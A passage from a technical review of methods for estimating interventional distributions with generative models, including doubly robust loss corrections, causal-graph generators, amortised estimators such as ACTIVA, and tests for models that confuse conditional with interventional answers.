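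| Mean baseline | 0.124 | 0.49 |
| Random forest, gene functions | 0.127 | 0.55 |
| Linear model, descriptions from training data | 0.143 | 0.48 |
| No change | 0.146 | 0.33 |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.45 |
| Large Perturbation Model | 0.251 | 0.27 |

Only the random forest with scFoundation descriptions beat the mean baseline on both measures. The correlations use changes from control, which helps the baseline, but leaving out unchanged genes helps models that wrongly predict changes in those genes. Every method ran with its default settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking.

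OCCAM addresses a different problem: predicting a perturbation's effect in one cell line from data on that perturbation in other cell lines. Its predictions clearly vary by perturbation, and it distinguished perturbations better than four other deep models and all the simple baselines. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 in liver cells, where it had trained on other perturbations, and 0.64 in embryonic stem cells, which were not in its training data.

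Its predicted expression levels were much less reliable. In the stem cells, all five deep models had errors more than ten times as large as those from returning the average control cell. A laboratory could use such a model to rank perturbations, but not to predict how active a gene will be. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) found the same combination in simulated cells. Their model had a centroid accuracy of 0.96, but its typical error over all genes was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the mean baseline.

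For pairs of genes, OCCAM's mean absolute error was 16% lower than that of the additive rule, which had beaten all seven models in 2025. OCCAM was also more accurate for the pairs whose joint effect differed most from the sum of the two genes' separate effects. However, the additive rule's predictions still distinguished the pairs from one another better.

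## Density estimators designed for interventional queries

A network fitted to hospital records by maximum likelihood learns P(Y | X=x), whatever its architecture. To estimate P(Y | do(X=x)) instead, researchers have corrected the training loss for measured confounders, built a causal graph into the generator, or trained a network on simulated systems where they can perform any intervention. Each approach relies on information that the records do not contain, and if that information is wrong, the estimator can still give the conditional or the insensitive answer.

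### Correcting the loss for measured confounders

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Normalizing Flows for Interventional Density Estimation*, estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under a treatment, because averages can mislead. In their simulated example, treated and untreated outcomes have the same mean (4.77) and variance (4.06). But if the outcome is a risk score and anything below 5 counts as a success, the success rate is 63% with treatment and 51% without.

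Interventional Normalizing Flows requires records of the confounders, the treatment and the outcome. It trains two kinds of normalizing flow, one after the other. The nuisance flow estimates the propensity of treatment and the distribution of the outcome for each combination of treatment and confounders. ("Nuisance" is the statistical term for something we must estimate but do not want for its own sake.) A separate target flow for each treatment then estimates the distribution of the outcome under that treatment, without the confounders as input.

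The simplest way to train the target flow is to take every patient in the records, treated or not, generate the outcomes that the nuisance flow predicts under treatment, and fit the target flow to them. This carries out the adjustment formula by simulation, but it also copies the nuisance flow's errors. The one-step bias correction uses the recorded outcomes of treated patients to cancel these errors. For a patient with confounders z and recorded outcome y, the corrected loss is

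ℓ̂(z) + (T / ê(z)) × (ℓ(y) − ℓ̂(z))

where T is 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and ê(z) is the estimated propensity. ℓ(y) is the target flow's loss on the recorded outcome, and ℓ̂(z) is its average loss on the outcomes that the nuisance flow predicts for such a patient. The loss here is the negative log-density.

The target flow gives a proper density that we can sample from directly. Without it, every query would require averaging the nuisance flow's predictions over the whole dataset. On 24 partly simulated datasets from a 2018 causal inference competition, the full method gave the best held-out density in 28% of runs, compared with 19% for the runner-up and 5% for the same method without the bias correction. On a smaller medical benchmark, the correction improved the average log-density by only about 0.01, much less than the variation between test splits.

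Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025), in *DoubleGen*, apply the same correction to any generative model trained by minimising a loss, including diffusion models, flow matching and autoregressive language models. Here ℓ is the loss the model normally uses. They split the data in half and use the auxiliary models fitted to one half to correct the loss on the other, so that overfitting does not distort the correction.

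They illustrate the method by asking what photographs of celebrities would look like if everyone smiled. Human annotators labelled 65% of the smiling faces as female, compared with 58% of all faces, so a model trained only on smiling faces generates too many women. The researchers trained on 162,770 photographs and adjusted for 31 recorded attributes. In some runs, they deliberately trained an auxiliary model on too many dark-haired people to make it less accurate. The table gives a standard distance between sets of face images, scaled so that the model trained only on smiling faces scores 1, and lower scores are better.

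| Auxiliary models | Outcome model alone | Propensity weights alone | DoubleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Outcome model spoiled | 1.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Propensity model spoiled | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Both spoiled | 1.90 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

DoubleGen did well when at least one of its two auxiliary models was accurate. When both were inaccurate, it did no better than the uncorrected model and somewhat worse than weighting alone.

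A second test used Amazon reviews with a simulated treatment, so the correct answer was known. The error in the distribution of star ratings was 0.036 for the uncorrected language model and 0.017 for DoubleGen. Weighting with the correct propensities reduced it to 0.005, so DoubleGen's extra protection can reduce accuracy somewhat when the propensities are already right.

### Why one correct auxiliary model is enough

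Statisticians call this property double robustness. If the outcome model is right, recorded outcomes differ from its predictions only by chance, so the correction averages to zero whatever the weights are. If the propensities are right, the weighted treated patients are representative of all patients, so the correction equals the outcome model's average error and cancels it.

We can check this on the 1,000 hospital patients by replacing the loss with recovery (1 or 0), so that the formula estimates the recovery rate if everybody were treated. An outcome model that ignores severity predicts 0.45 for everyone. The 50 treated mild cases have a recovery rate 0.45 above this prediction, and each has a weight of 10, which adds 225 recoveries. The 450 treated severe cases have a recovery rate 0.05 below it, and each has a weight of 1/0.9, which removes 25. The net correction is 200 recoveries per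 1,000 patients, or 0.20, which raises the estimate from 0.45 to the true rate of 0.65.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores severity | Correct | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Ignores treatment | Correct | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correct | Ignores severity | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ignores severity | Ignores severity | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
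| Ignores treatment | Ignores severity | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

If the propensities are correct, the correction fixes both the conditional answer (0.45) and the insensitive answer (0.60). When neither model is correct, some or all of the error remains. Luedtke and Fukumizu's error bound for diffusion models contains the product of the two auxiliary models' errors, so halving both errors cuts that part of the bound to a quarter.

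Double robustness does not protect against a missing confounder. If the hospital never recorded severity, a recovery rate of 0.45 and a propensity of 0.5 would both be correct for the recorded variables. The corrected estimate would still be 0.45, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

The method also depends on overlap. Luedtke and Fukumizu assume that the propensity never falls below a fixed positive value. Weak overlap reduces the effective sample size, as it does with ordinary weighting. Where overlap fails completely, the data contain no outcomes that could correct the outcome model's extrapolation.

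DoubleGen's theory covers binary treatments. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* extends doubly robust generation to other kinds of intervention.

### Generators built on a causal graph

Someone with both the causal graph and observational data can train one small generator for each variable, as in the neural causal models of Xia and colleagues. Each generator takes its variable's direct causes as input and is trained to maximise the variable's likelihood.

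In the hospital example, replacing the treatment generator with the constant 1 and running the severity and recovery generators in causal order gives the correct recovery rate of 65%. This produces complete patient records, and non-descendants of the treatment need no special handling.

Luedtke and Fukumizu point out that errors accumulate along the chain, especially if an early variable is as complex as an image. If the severity generator produces 55% severely ill patients instead of 50%, the predicted recovery rate falls from 0.65 to 0.625 even though the recovery generator is perfect.

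Hidden common causes need more than the replacement of one generator. Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand*, give the example of a program that writes medical reports from X-rays. A doctor makes a diagnosis from the X-ray and writes the report from the diagnosis. The hospital affects both how the X-ray looks and how doctors write, but the data do not name the hospital. A model trained to predict the report from the X-ray would therefore learn to imitate a hospital's writing style from marks on the image. For an X-ray x that we choose ourselves, the correct distribution is

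P(report | do(X-ray = x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(report | x′, s)

where s is a diagnosis and x′ is another X-ray. To sample from it, we generate a diagnosis from x, draw an unrelated X-ray x′, and generate a report from the diagnosis and x′. Because x′ comes from the whole collection, the reports reflect the usual mixture of hospitals and not the one that x suggests.

The algorithm follows the identification method of Shpitser and Pearl, using the causal graph to determine which generators to train and how to connect them. It can use any conditional generator, including diffusion models. If the graph and the observational distribution do not determine the answer to a query, the algorithm reports failure, whereas an ordinary generator would return a sample anyway.

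### Sharing mechanisms between observational and interventional samples

An intervention changes only the mechanism of the variable it targets, so samples from every regime can help to train the other mechanisms. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, write the distribution under intervention k as

P_k(all variables) = Π P(V | direct causes of V) × Π P_k(V | direct causes of V)

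The first product runs over the variables that intervention k does not target, and the second runs over the variables it does target. Only the second has parameters specific to k.

This greatly reduces the problem of rare interventions. Suppose a genetic screen contains only ten cells in which gene A is switched off. The generator needs those cells only to learn what the intervention did to gene A itself. It learns how other genes respond to gene A from every cell in which those other genes were not the target. In the hospital example, an archive of 100,000 patients contains 5,000 treated mild cases, and a trial of 1,000 patients contains 250. Sharing the recovery mechanism across both datasets reduces the standard error of the recovery rate for treated mild cases from 0.019, using the trial alone, to 0.004.

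Brouillard and colleagues use this factorisation to find the graph, by maximising the likelihood of all the data minus a penalty for each arrow. In the Gaussian pair where X causes Y, for example, a model with the correct arrow can fit both the observational data and samples from do(X=5) with the same mechanism, Y = 0.8X + noise. With the arrow reversed, Y would have to keep its mean of 0 under do(X=5), but its mean in those samples is 4. They prove that the best-scoring graph is the true one if the data include interventions on every variable separately, the data are unlimited, the model is flexible enough and several further conditions hold. These include having no hidden common causes and no causal loops. The ban on loops makes the method hard to apply to genes that regulate each other.

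When a confounder is hidden, observational and interventional data may not fit the same mechanism. Without a record of severity, no single mechanism fits both the archive, where 45% of treated patients recover, and the trial, where 65% do. Ilse and colleagues solve this by adding a hidden variable to the shared mechanism. They prove that one such variable is enough, however many confounders there are, and that it needs only as many possible values as the treatment. Their flows needed fewer interventional samples in most of their tests.

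In the hospital, we can think of it as the treatment the doctors would have chosen. Half of all patients would have been treated, and these recover at a rate of 0.45. If everybody is treated and 65% recover, the other half must recover at a rate of 0.85, since 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.65. The archive therefore supplies one part of the mechanism, the recovery rate for the first half, and the trial lets us calculate the rate for the other half.

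For linear Gaussian systems in which Y does not affect X, Ilse and colleagues prove a surprisingly strong constraint:

variance of Y under do(X=x) = variance of Y given X=x + (difference in slopes)² × variance of X

Suppose the slope of Y on X in observational data is 0.8, X has variance 1, and Y has variance 0.36 given X. If an experiment holds X at a single value and Y then has variance 0.61, the causal slope, which is the slope of Y on X under intervention, must differ from the observational slope by 0.5. The causal slope is therefore either 0.3 or 1.3, even though the experiment never varied X.

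In *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021) remove the arrows into the variable being set and give the altered graph to a neural network, which outputs the parameters of a density model. Training maximises the likelihood of samples from each intervention, so the altered graph works like a detailed regime label. But this design does not force the model to share mechanisms between graphs, so the network may still have to learn a rare intervention mostly from samples of that intervention.

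### What a wrong graph does

Training each generator perfectly does not help if the graph is wrong. The table shows the results for the hospital example with unlimited observational data.

| Mistake in the graph | Treat everybody | Treat nobody | Fits the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Treatment affects severity, not the reverse | 0.45 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Severity does not affect recovery | 0.45 | 0.75 | No |
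| Treatment does not affect recovery | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |

The reversed arrow is the most dangerous of these mistakes because the generator still reproduces the records perfectly. A missing arrow worsens the fit, so a careful analyst could notice it. Here the reversed arrow implies that treating everybody would make 90% of patients severely ill, so the generator gives the conditional answer. In the Gaussian pair, a reversed arrow can cause either the conditional or the insensitive answer, depending on which model is true.

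### Training on simulated causal systems

Amortised estimators learn from simulated systems, where developers can generate the correct answer to an interventional question. The developers draw a random causal system, generate an observational dataset from it, choose an intervention and simulate the results. They then train a network to maximise the likelihood of those results given the dataset and the intervention. After training on many such systems, the network can take a new dataset and an intervention and return an interventional distribution in one pass, without a causal graph.

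Four estimators of this kind appeared in 2025. *Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) explains that the four estimators train on different kinds of systems. CausalPFN trains only on systems in which the recorded variables are sufficient for adjustment. Do-PFN, MACE-TNP and ACTIVA do not restrict the causal graph, so they have to allow for different causal directions. MACE-TNP needs the exact value to which a variable is set, while ACTIVA needs only the variable's name and a label for the intervention. ACTIVA also predicts all the variables jointly.

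### Why the ideal prediction is a mixture

Training on simulations does not make observationally equivalent models distinguishable. Suppose a simulator produces the two-variable Gaussian pair, using model A (X causes Y) 75% of the time and model B (Y causes X) 25% of the time. Under do(X=5), the prediction with the highest expected log-likelihood is the overall distribution of the training targets from both models:

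0.75 × N(4, 0.36) + 0.25 × N(0, 1)

*ACTIVA* proves the general version:

ideal prediction = Σ_M P_M(variables | do(X)) × P_sim(M | observational distribution, do(X))

The sum runs over the observationally equivalent models M, and P_sim is how often the simulator produces each of them for that intervention.

The proof follows ACTIVA's architecture. During training, an encoder receives both the observational and the interventional samples and compresses them into a code, which a decoder turns into an interventional distribution. A second network, the prior, receives only the observational data and the intervention, and is trained to match the encoder's distribution of codes. Since the prior cannot distinguish equivalent models, its best solution is to match the average of the encoder's distributions over all of them. Decoding codes drawn from this average gives the mixture.

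The result assumes unlimited samples, a prior flexible enough to represent the average, and an encoder and decoder that reproduce every simulated interventional distribution exactly. The paper calls this last condition demanding and says real networks are unlikely to meet it. If all the equivalent models give the same distribution for an intervention, the mixture equals the correct distribution.

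The developers tested the theorem on the Gaussian pair with 1,024 training tasks, 75% of them from model A. The trained network predicted two peaks, with means of 3.993 and −0.006 and variances of 0.363 and 1.016. It gave model A a weight of 0.732, close to the simulator's 0.750. The test was deliberately easy, because every task used the same 50 observational samples. It shows that the network can learn the mixture, but not that it can recognise equivalent models in new datasets.

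The average of this prediction is 3, which is wrong under both models. The two peaks are more informative because they show that the data leave two possibilities open.

### Results against a purely conditional baseline

ACTIVA's main benchmarks compare it with a baseline that fits a Gaussian to the observational data and returns the conditional distribution. The table gives the energy distance between the predicted and true interventional distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. "Beta" refers to non-Gaussian noise, and SERGIO simulates gene expression.

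| Test systems | Descendants: ACTIVA | Descendants: conditional | Non-descendants: ACTIVA | Non-descendants: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 2 variables | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 1.43 |
| Beta, 2 variables | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 3.69 |
| Gaussian, 8 variables | 2.75 | 2.74 | 0.46 | 4.03 |
| Beta, 8 variables | 2.28 | 3.04 | 0.27 | 4.28 |
| SERGIO, 8 genes | 1.86 | 1.97 | 0.87 | 2.67 |
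| SERGIO, shifted, 11 genes | 7.63 | 3.00 | 1.87 | 8.20 |

ACTIVA far outperforms the baseline on non-descendants, where the baseline predicts effects that do not exist. On descendants, the baseline often does about as well. This is expected with two variables, because without hidden confounders the conditional distribution equals the interventional one whenever X causes Y. A benchmark that tested only descendants would miss most of ACTIVA's advantage.

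In the last row, the test systems had more genes and different simulator settings than the training systems. ACTIVA's energy distance on descendants was more than twice the baseline's, but its log-likelihood was still better there, so the ranking depends on the measure. The shift was fairly mild, since the same simulator produced the training and test data.

Knowing the graph can help more than training on simulations. On descendants in the eight-variable Gaussian systems, a linear model with the true graph had an energy distance of 0.53, compared with 2.75 for ACTIVA. On the unshifted SERGIO data, the two had about the same energy distance, but ACTIVA had a much better log-likelihood. Each SERGIO dataset has only 30 observational samples, which is little data for fitting a model from scratch, while ACTIVA has already trained on many similar systems.

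### The simulator as a set of causal assumptions

An amortised estimator does not need causal assumptions from the user, because its developers built them into the simulator. If they reversed the proportions in the Gaussian pair, so that model A made up 25% of the systems, the average prediction for Y would change from 3 to 1 with the same data. If they included only model A, the network would predict a mean of 4, and its output would show no uncertainty about which model is true. If the true system were model B, 4 would be the conditional mean rather than the interventional one.

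The same applies to hidden confounders. An estimator trained only on systems whose recorded variables are sufficient for adjustment would ideally predict 0.45 for treating everybody, given the hospital's records without severity. Corrected training losses also fail on these records because they rely on the same assumption, but with them the analyst has to make it explicitly.

A simulator can also provide too little training signal for a network to learn the difference between interventional and observational predictions. Reuter and colleagues found that the two usually differed only slightly in their most realistic simulator. In that case, giving the conditional answer instead of the interventional one raises the network's training loss only slightly, much as ignoring rare interventions does.

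A simulator can differ greatly from the system of interest. For example, in *Amortized Interventional Forecasting for Multivariate CIR Processes*, Sauter, Kandhai and colleagues (2026) adapted ACTIVA to predict how stress at one company affects the price of insurance against other companies' defaults. They based their simulator on 661 real price series, but a simulated shock lost half its size in 2.5 or 8.9 days, depending on the version, compared with 21 days in the real data. Large daily moves occurred in 36% of simulated windows and 77% of real ones. They say both differences make the simulated task easier, so their results are probably optimistic.

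Even on simulated data, the original ACTIVA's error was at most 9% lower on non-descendants than on descendants, although non-descendants should be easier to predict because the intervention does not change their distribution. A conditional baseline had the same problem. The adapted model, which treats time explicitly, reduced its error by 51% and 56% in the two versions of the simulator. Sauter and colleagues note that a bank relying on the conditional baseline would prepare for losses that the shock cannot cause.

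### Supplying part of the graph

Users often know some causal relations but not the whole graph. For example, a variable measured on Monday cannot be an effect of one measured on Tuesday. Retraining an estimator for every such fact would take a lot of computation, so Reuter and colleagues built a network that accepts partial causal knowledge as input. For each pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first affects the second, directly or indirectly, −1 if it does not, and 0 if this is unknown. The network uses these entries to adjust the attention weights between variables. Training hides varying numbers of entries, so one network can work with any amount of causal knowledge.

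In a two-variable test where the data did not reveal the causal direction, the network gave equal weight to both directions until it was given the correct one. It then predicted the correct distribution.

They also tested the method on partly simulated benchmarks in which adjusting for the recorded characteristics is sufficient. The partial graph encoded only that fact and left the relations among the characteristics unknown. The table gives the relative error in the estimated average treatment effect. Always predicting no effect would score 1.

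| Benchmark | Ordinary predictor | Causal network, no graph | Causal network, partial graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

The partial graph helped on three of the four benchmarks. On ACIC and CPS, the ordinary predictor beat the causal network without a graph, probably because conditioning on the treatment and all the characteristics is correct in these benchmarks. The causal network also has to allow for systems in which this conditioning would be wrong. PSID has very unequal numbers of treated and untreated people, and every method did poorly on it until the researchers rebalanced the data.

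CausalPFN did best overall on these benchmarks, which satisfy the assumption built into its training. On simulated systems that violated this assumption, the network with graph information did clearly better, but that network was neither trained nor tested on systems with hidden variables.

When Reuter and colleagues gave the network incorrect causal directions, its accuracy fell quickly as the share of errors rose. It fell much less when they marked the same relations as unknown instead.

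## Tests that detect observational behaviour in a model

Developers usually judge a generative model by how well it predicts held-out records or how realistic its samples look. Neither test can show whether the model answers interventional queries correctly, because models with the same observational distribution get the same score even if their interventional answers differ. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) makes this point about discriminators, networks that try to tell generated samples from real ones. A discriminator that sees only observational samples cannot distinguish such models, however powerful it is.

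An observational test can even favour the wrong answer. Suppose three models predict recovery in the hospital example from treatment alone. The table gives their average log loss (negative log-likelihood; lower is better) on ordinary records and on a trial that treats a random half of its patients.

| Model | Predicted recovery, treated / untreated | Loss on ordinary records | Loss on trial records |
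|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interventional answer | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.710 | 0.668 |
| Conditional answer | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.755 |
| Insensitive answer | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The correct interventional answer scores worst on ordinary records. Pooling ordinary and trial records does not help much. The conditional answer scores best until trial records make up 37% of the test set, and then the insensitive answer scores best until they make up 88%.

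A model with a regime label could give the right answer for each kind of record. But if trial records are as rare in the test set as they were in the pooled training data, its advantage over the conditional answer is easy to overlook in the average test loss. On the trial records alone, its loss is 0.668, compared with 0.755 for the conditional answer.

### Two kinds of overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns accidental features of its training samples, so it does worse on new samples from the same distribution. Testing on held-out records detects this, and more data usually reduces it. A model that has overfitted to the observational regime does as well on new observational records as on its training records, but it does poorly under interventions, and more observational data will not fix this.

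A model's loss can differ between regimes even if the model does not have the second problem. Even a flawless model with a regime label would have a loss of 0.625 on the ordinary records and 0.668 on the trial, because recovery is harder to predict in the trial. We should therefore compare a model's loss in each regime with the losses of other methods in that regime.

### Scoring the two wrong answers

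The hospital example also shows why a single average error is not enough. In that example, the models predict both recovery and the share of patients who are severely ill, and treatment cannot change that share.

| | Error in each recovery rate | Predicted effect on recovery | Share severely ill, treating nobody / everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | +0.10 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Conditional answer | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
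| Insensitive answer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

Averaged over both variables, the error is 0.30 for the conditional answer and 0.025 for the insensitive one. The insensitive answer looks nearly perfect, although it contains no treatment effect. With 99 non-descendants and one descendant, its average error would be 0.0005.

Errors on descendants and non-descendants therefore need separate scores. Any predicted change in a non-descendant is wrong, so non-descendants are a good test for the conditional answer. The insensitive answer fails on descendants, where the size and sign of the predicted effect matter as well as the average error. Testing only descendants can hide the conditional answer, as it would have in *ACTIVA*'s benchmarks.

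In a simulation, the causal graph identifies the descendants of the intervened variable. In real data, any variable that researchers measured before the intervention is a non-descendant. Researchers could also treat a variable as a non-descendant if it did not change significantly in an experiment, but this would misclassify descendants that the intervention affects only weakly.

The variable being set belongs in neither group. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out when scoring predicted consequences, because a model could get its value right by copying it from the command.

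### Checking overlap and holding out interventions

Testing should start by checking which combinations of situation and action appear in the training data. Counting treated and untreated patients is not enough, since a hospital may have many of both and still never treat a mild case. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. World models are trained on recordings of an expert pursuing one goal, such as pushing a block, and then tested on a different goal, such as moving around the block. The recordings cover each position and each action in the new task, but many of the combinations are rare.

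Nam and colleagues measure how rare the test samples are relative to the training data by fitting a smooth joint density to the training states and actions. They find the density below which 1% of the training samples fall, then calculate the share of test samples above it. A low share indicates that the model will have to extrapolate.

Whether extrapolation fails can depend on the task. When models were given the exact positions of objects instead of images, their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand on new tasks that involved handling objects. On tasks that involved only free movement, errors grew far less and sometimes fell.

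Good overlap doesn't rule out confounding either. If the hospital's records leave out severity, overlap looks perfect, but the conditional answer is still wrong. The density estimate also becomes unreliable when there are many variables.

The next step is to hold out whole interventions as well as individual samples. New samples from an intervention in the training data can reveal ordinary overfitting, while an intervention absent from training tests whether the model can predict a new effect.

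The difficulty of this test depends on which interventions the developers hold out. If the training data include doses of 4 and 6 milligrams, the model may only need to interpolate to predict the effect of 5 milligrams. But failure may be unavoidable if nothing in the data connects the new intervention to the old ones. Developers should therefore report how similar the held-out interventions are to those in training.

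### Separate scores and simple baselines

A test should report results for each regime, and ideally for each intervention, alongside those of three baselines: the no-change baseline, the average-intervention baseline (the mean baseline of the gene studies) and the conditional baseline. If a model cannot beat the no-change and average-intervention baselines on descendants, the test provides no evidence that it has learned anything about individual interventions. If the model's predictions are closer to the conditional baseline than to the experimental results, confounding is the likely problem.

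Without a baseline, a score can look better than it is. In *DoTime*'s test of eight causal structures, the network trained on interventional data got the direction right 66% of the time, while predicting the outcome's average before the intervention got it right 67% of the time. A second network with the same capacity but only observational training scored 57%, which suggests that interventional training helped.

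When there is no confounding, the conditional baseline is correct and a good model can only match it, so comparing the two is hard to interpret. Test cases should therefore include some where the conditional and interventional answers clearly differ, such as Xun's simulated systems, in which the correlation and the effect have opposite signs.

*DoTime* also includes systems in which a confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, but the treatment has no effect on the outcome. These systems detect models that predict an effect from correlation alone. But a model that ignores the treatment also passes, so these tests are only useful alongside cases with a real effect.

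### Swapping the intervention label

A simple way to test whether a trained model's predictions depend on the intervention is to give it the wrong intervention and see whether they change. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) applies this test to a model that predicts what a robot will observe next. The researchers replaced the robot's actions with actions from another recording of the same task, then compared both predictions with what had happened. Across 36,843 pairs, the true actions gave the better prediction in 89.3% to 95.2% of cases, depending on how far ahead the model predicted.

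Such a result shows that the model uses its action input, but not that it predicts the effects of actions correctly. For the hospital example, the table gives the log loss on ordinary records, first with the treatment each patient received and then with the treatments swapped.

| Model | True treatment | Swapped treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interventional answer | 0.710 | 0.647 |
| Conditional answer | 0.625 | 0.820 |
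| Insensitive answer | 0.673 | 0.673 |

The test correctly identifies the insensitive model, whose loss does not change. But on ordinary records the conditional model passes easily, while the correct interventional model appears to improve when it gets the wrong treatment. This happens because the treatment in those records is a clue to severity, and the swap removes or reverses that clue. The test works properly on trial records, where swapping raises the correct model's loss from 0.668 to 0.689 and lowers the conditional model's from 0.755 to 0.690. Developers should therefore run the test on randomised interventions if they have them.

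The test can also mislead when swapping the action would make little real difference in that state. Nam and colleagues measure how much a model's internal prediction changes when they replace the action, and warn that a small change does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong. But they found that models responded less to actions in situations where the expert nearly always behaved the same way, such as approaching the block in the pushing task. We would expect this if the models had partly learned to predict the expert's behaviour instead of the effect of the action.

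*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) distinguishes two tests. The first shuffles actions between examples to show whether a model's predictions depend on them at all. A model that passes can still fail the second, which writes the same command in a different form and checks that the prediction stays the same.

### Comparing actions from the same starting state

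A stronger test starts from one state, tries two different actions, and compares the predicted difference in outcome with the real one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends this and notes that most benchmarks measure the quality of a model's output without testing whether its predictions change appropriately with the action. The earlier comparison of failing and successful robot actions from the same starting point is a test of this kind.

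Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a simple score. They change one action slightly, let both the simulator and the model continue for a few steps, and calculate

error = |predicted change − true change| / |true change|

A perfect model scores 0 and a model that ignores the action scores 1. In the hospital example, where the true effect is +0.10, the conditional answer of −0.30 scores 4. The score ranks the two wrong answers in the same order as average error does, but the insensitive answer no longer looks nearly perfect.

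Gaggar and colleagues used the score to compare three sets of training data, each with 100,000 interactions, for the part of a robot world model that predicts motion. The sets were expert demonstrations, demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, and samples from a uniform grid over the workspace. The first two produced similar errors in the predicted state, but the model trained with noisy actions predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% more accurately for pushing a cube and 48% more accurately for inserting a peg. The uniform grid did worst on both measures, probably because it spread the samples too thinly.

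Subtracting one prediction from another cancels any constant error, so a model can score well even if its predicted positions are all wrong by the same amount. Testing small changes to an expert's actions also shows little about how well the model predicts the results of reckless actions. The main practical limit is that both runs must start from exactly the same state, which is possible only in simulation. If outcomes are random, the runs should also use the same random numbers, or part of the difference between them will be noise.

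*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) describes another way the test can mislead. Subramanian copied the full state of a simulated soft object and applied a different force to each copy. One step later, the particles had always moved differently, but in 41.5% of cases the two images were identical, so no model that predicts images could have distinguished those actions.

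Subramanian therefore looked separately at 579 cases where the images differed clearly. The model's predictions still barely changed. In two training runs, they typically moved about 7% and 15% as far as the encoded images did (0.5% and 2.2% in squared distance).

To check whether the model was unresponsive in general, Subramanian kept the action fixed and shifted the encoded starting state by an equivalent amount. The squared change in the prediction was typically 190 and 53 times as large as when the action changed, so the model responded to states but almost ignored actions. However, the shifts were in random directions and may have produced states that never occur in the data, and a network might react unusually strongly to such states.

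Accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions. In one of *AnyGoal*'s navigation tasks, models that learned from images predicted the new task more accurately than the original one but planned worse on it. Developers who intend to use a model for planning should test its plans as well as its predictions.

### Scoring whole distributions

A prediction can get the average outcome right and the rest of the distribution wrong, so tests should also score the whole distribution. Log-likelihood and energy distance do this if the test data contain enough samples for each intervention.

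Distributional scores can also miss errors. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for gene-perturbation models, includes two scores that compare the overall spread of predicted and measured changes but ignore which gene changed. A model could do well on both by predicting the right sizes of change, even if it assigned them all to the wrong genes. Correlations that pair each gene's predicted change with its measured change do not have this weakness.

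The benchmark also includes a procedure for testing a metric before applying it to models. The procedure starts with the average response over all perturbations and gradually mixes in a real repeated measurement of the perturbation being evaluated. With a good metric, the score should improve as the share of real measurement rises. If it does not, we can infer little about a model from a poor score on that metric.

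### Checking density ratios

Mahadevan describes a check for density ratios, the weights that make observational samples imitate an intervention. If the ratio is right, the weighted average of any quantity f in held-out observational data should equal its average in interventional data:

weighted gap = |average of f × ratio in observational data − average of f in interventional data|

The same gap without weights is the baseline, because weighting is worthwhile only if it brings the averages closer together.

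In the hospital example, the correct ratio for treating everybody is 0 for untreated patients, 10 for treated mild cases and 1.11 for treated severe cases. The weighted recovery rate is then 0.65, so the gap is 0. Without weights, the recovery rate is 0.60 and the gap is 0.05. If a model ignores severity and gives every treated patient a weight of 2, the weighted recovery rate is 0.45 and the gap is 0.20, four times the gap without weights.

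Those wrong weights still pass some checks. They average 1, as they should, and they correctly make the share of treated patients 100%. Mahadevan stresses that passing a limited number of checks does not prove the whole ratio is right. On the synthetic Gaussian dataset described earlier, where the weighted average was off by about 2.0, the average of the square was off by only 0.11.

The largest gaps came from comparing countries in PISA, the international school survey. They were 4.1 for the average and 20.0 for the average of the square, even though the variables were standardised indices. Mahadevan attributes these large gaps to the groups being too different for the weights to work. The example tests the weights under weak overlap rather than a causal claim, because countries are not interventions. The unweighted gaps are missing here too.

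Weak overlap makes the result unreliable because it depends on very few samples. If the hospital treated only five patients, 1% of its mild cases, one more recovery among them would raise the estimated recovery rate by 0.10, as much as the true effect of the treatment.

### Choosing the interventions that reveal most

Averaging error over interventions can hide a serious failure. If a model's error is 0.01 for 99 interventions and 0.50 for one, the average is only about 0.015. Eslami therefore recommends reporting the worst error as well as the average, and choosing test interventions adversarially to make the error as large as possible.

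If experimental results already exist, developers can search them for the case where the model's error is largest. Before an experiment, they can't calculate the error because the true result is unknown. Eslami's method instead keeps a set of causal models that fit the data so far and performs the intervention for which their predictions differ most. It then discards the models that the result contradicts and repeats the process.

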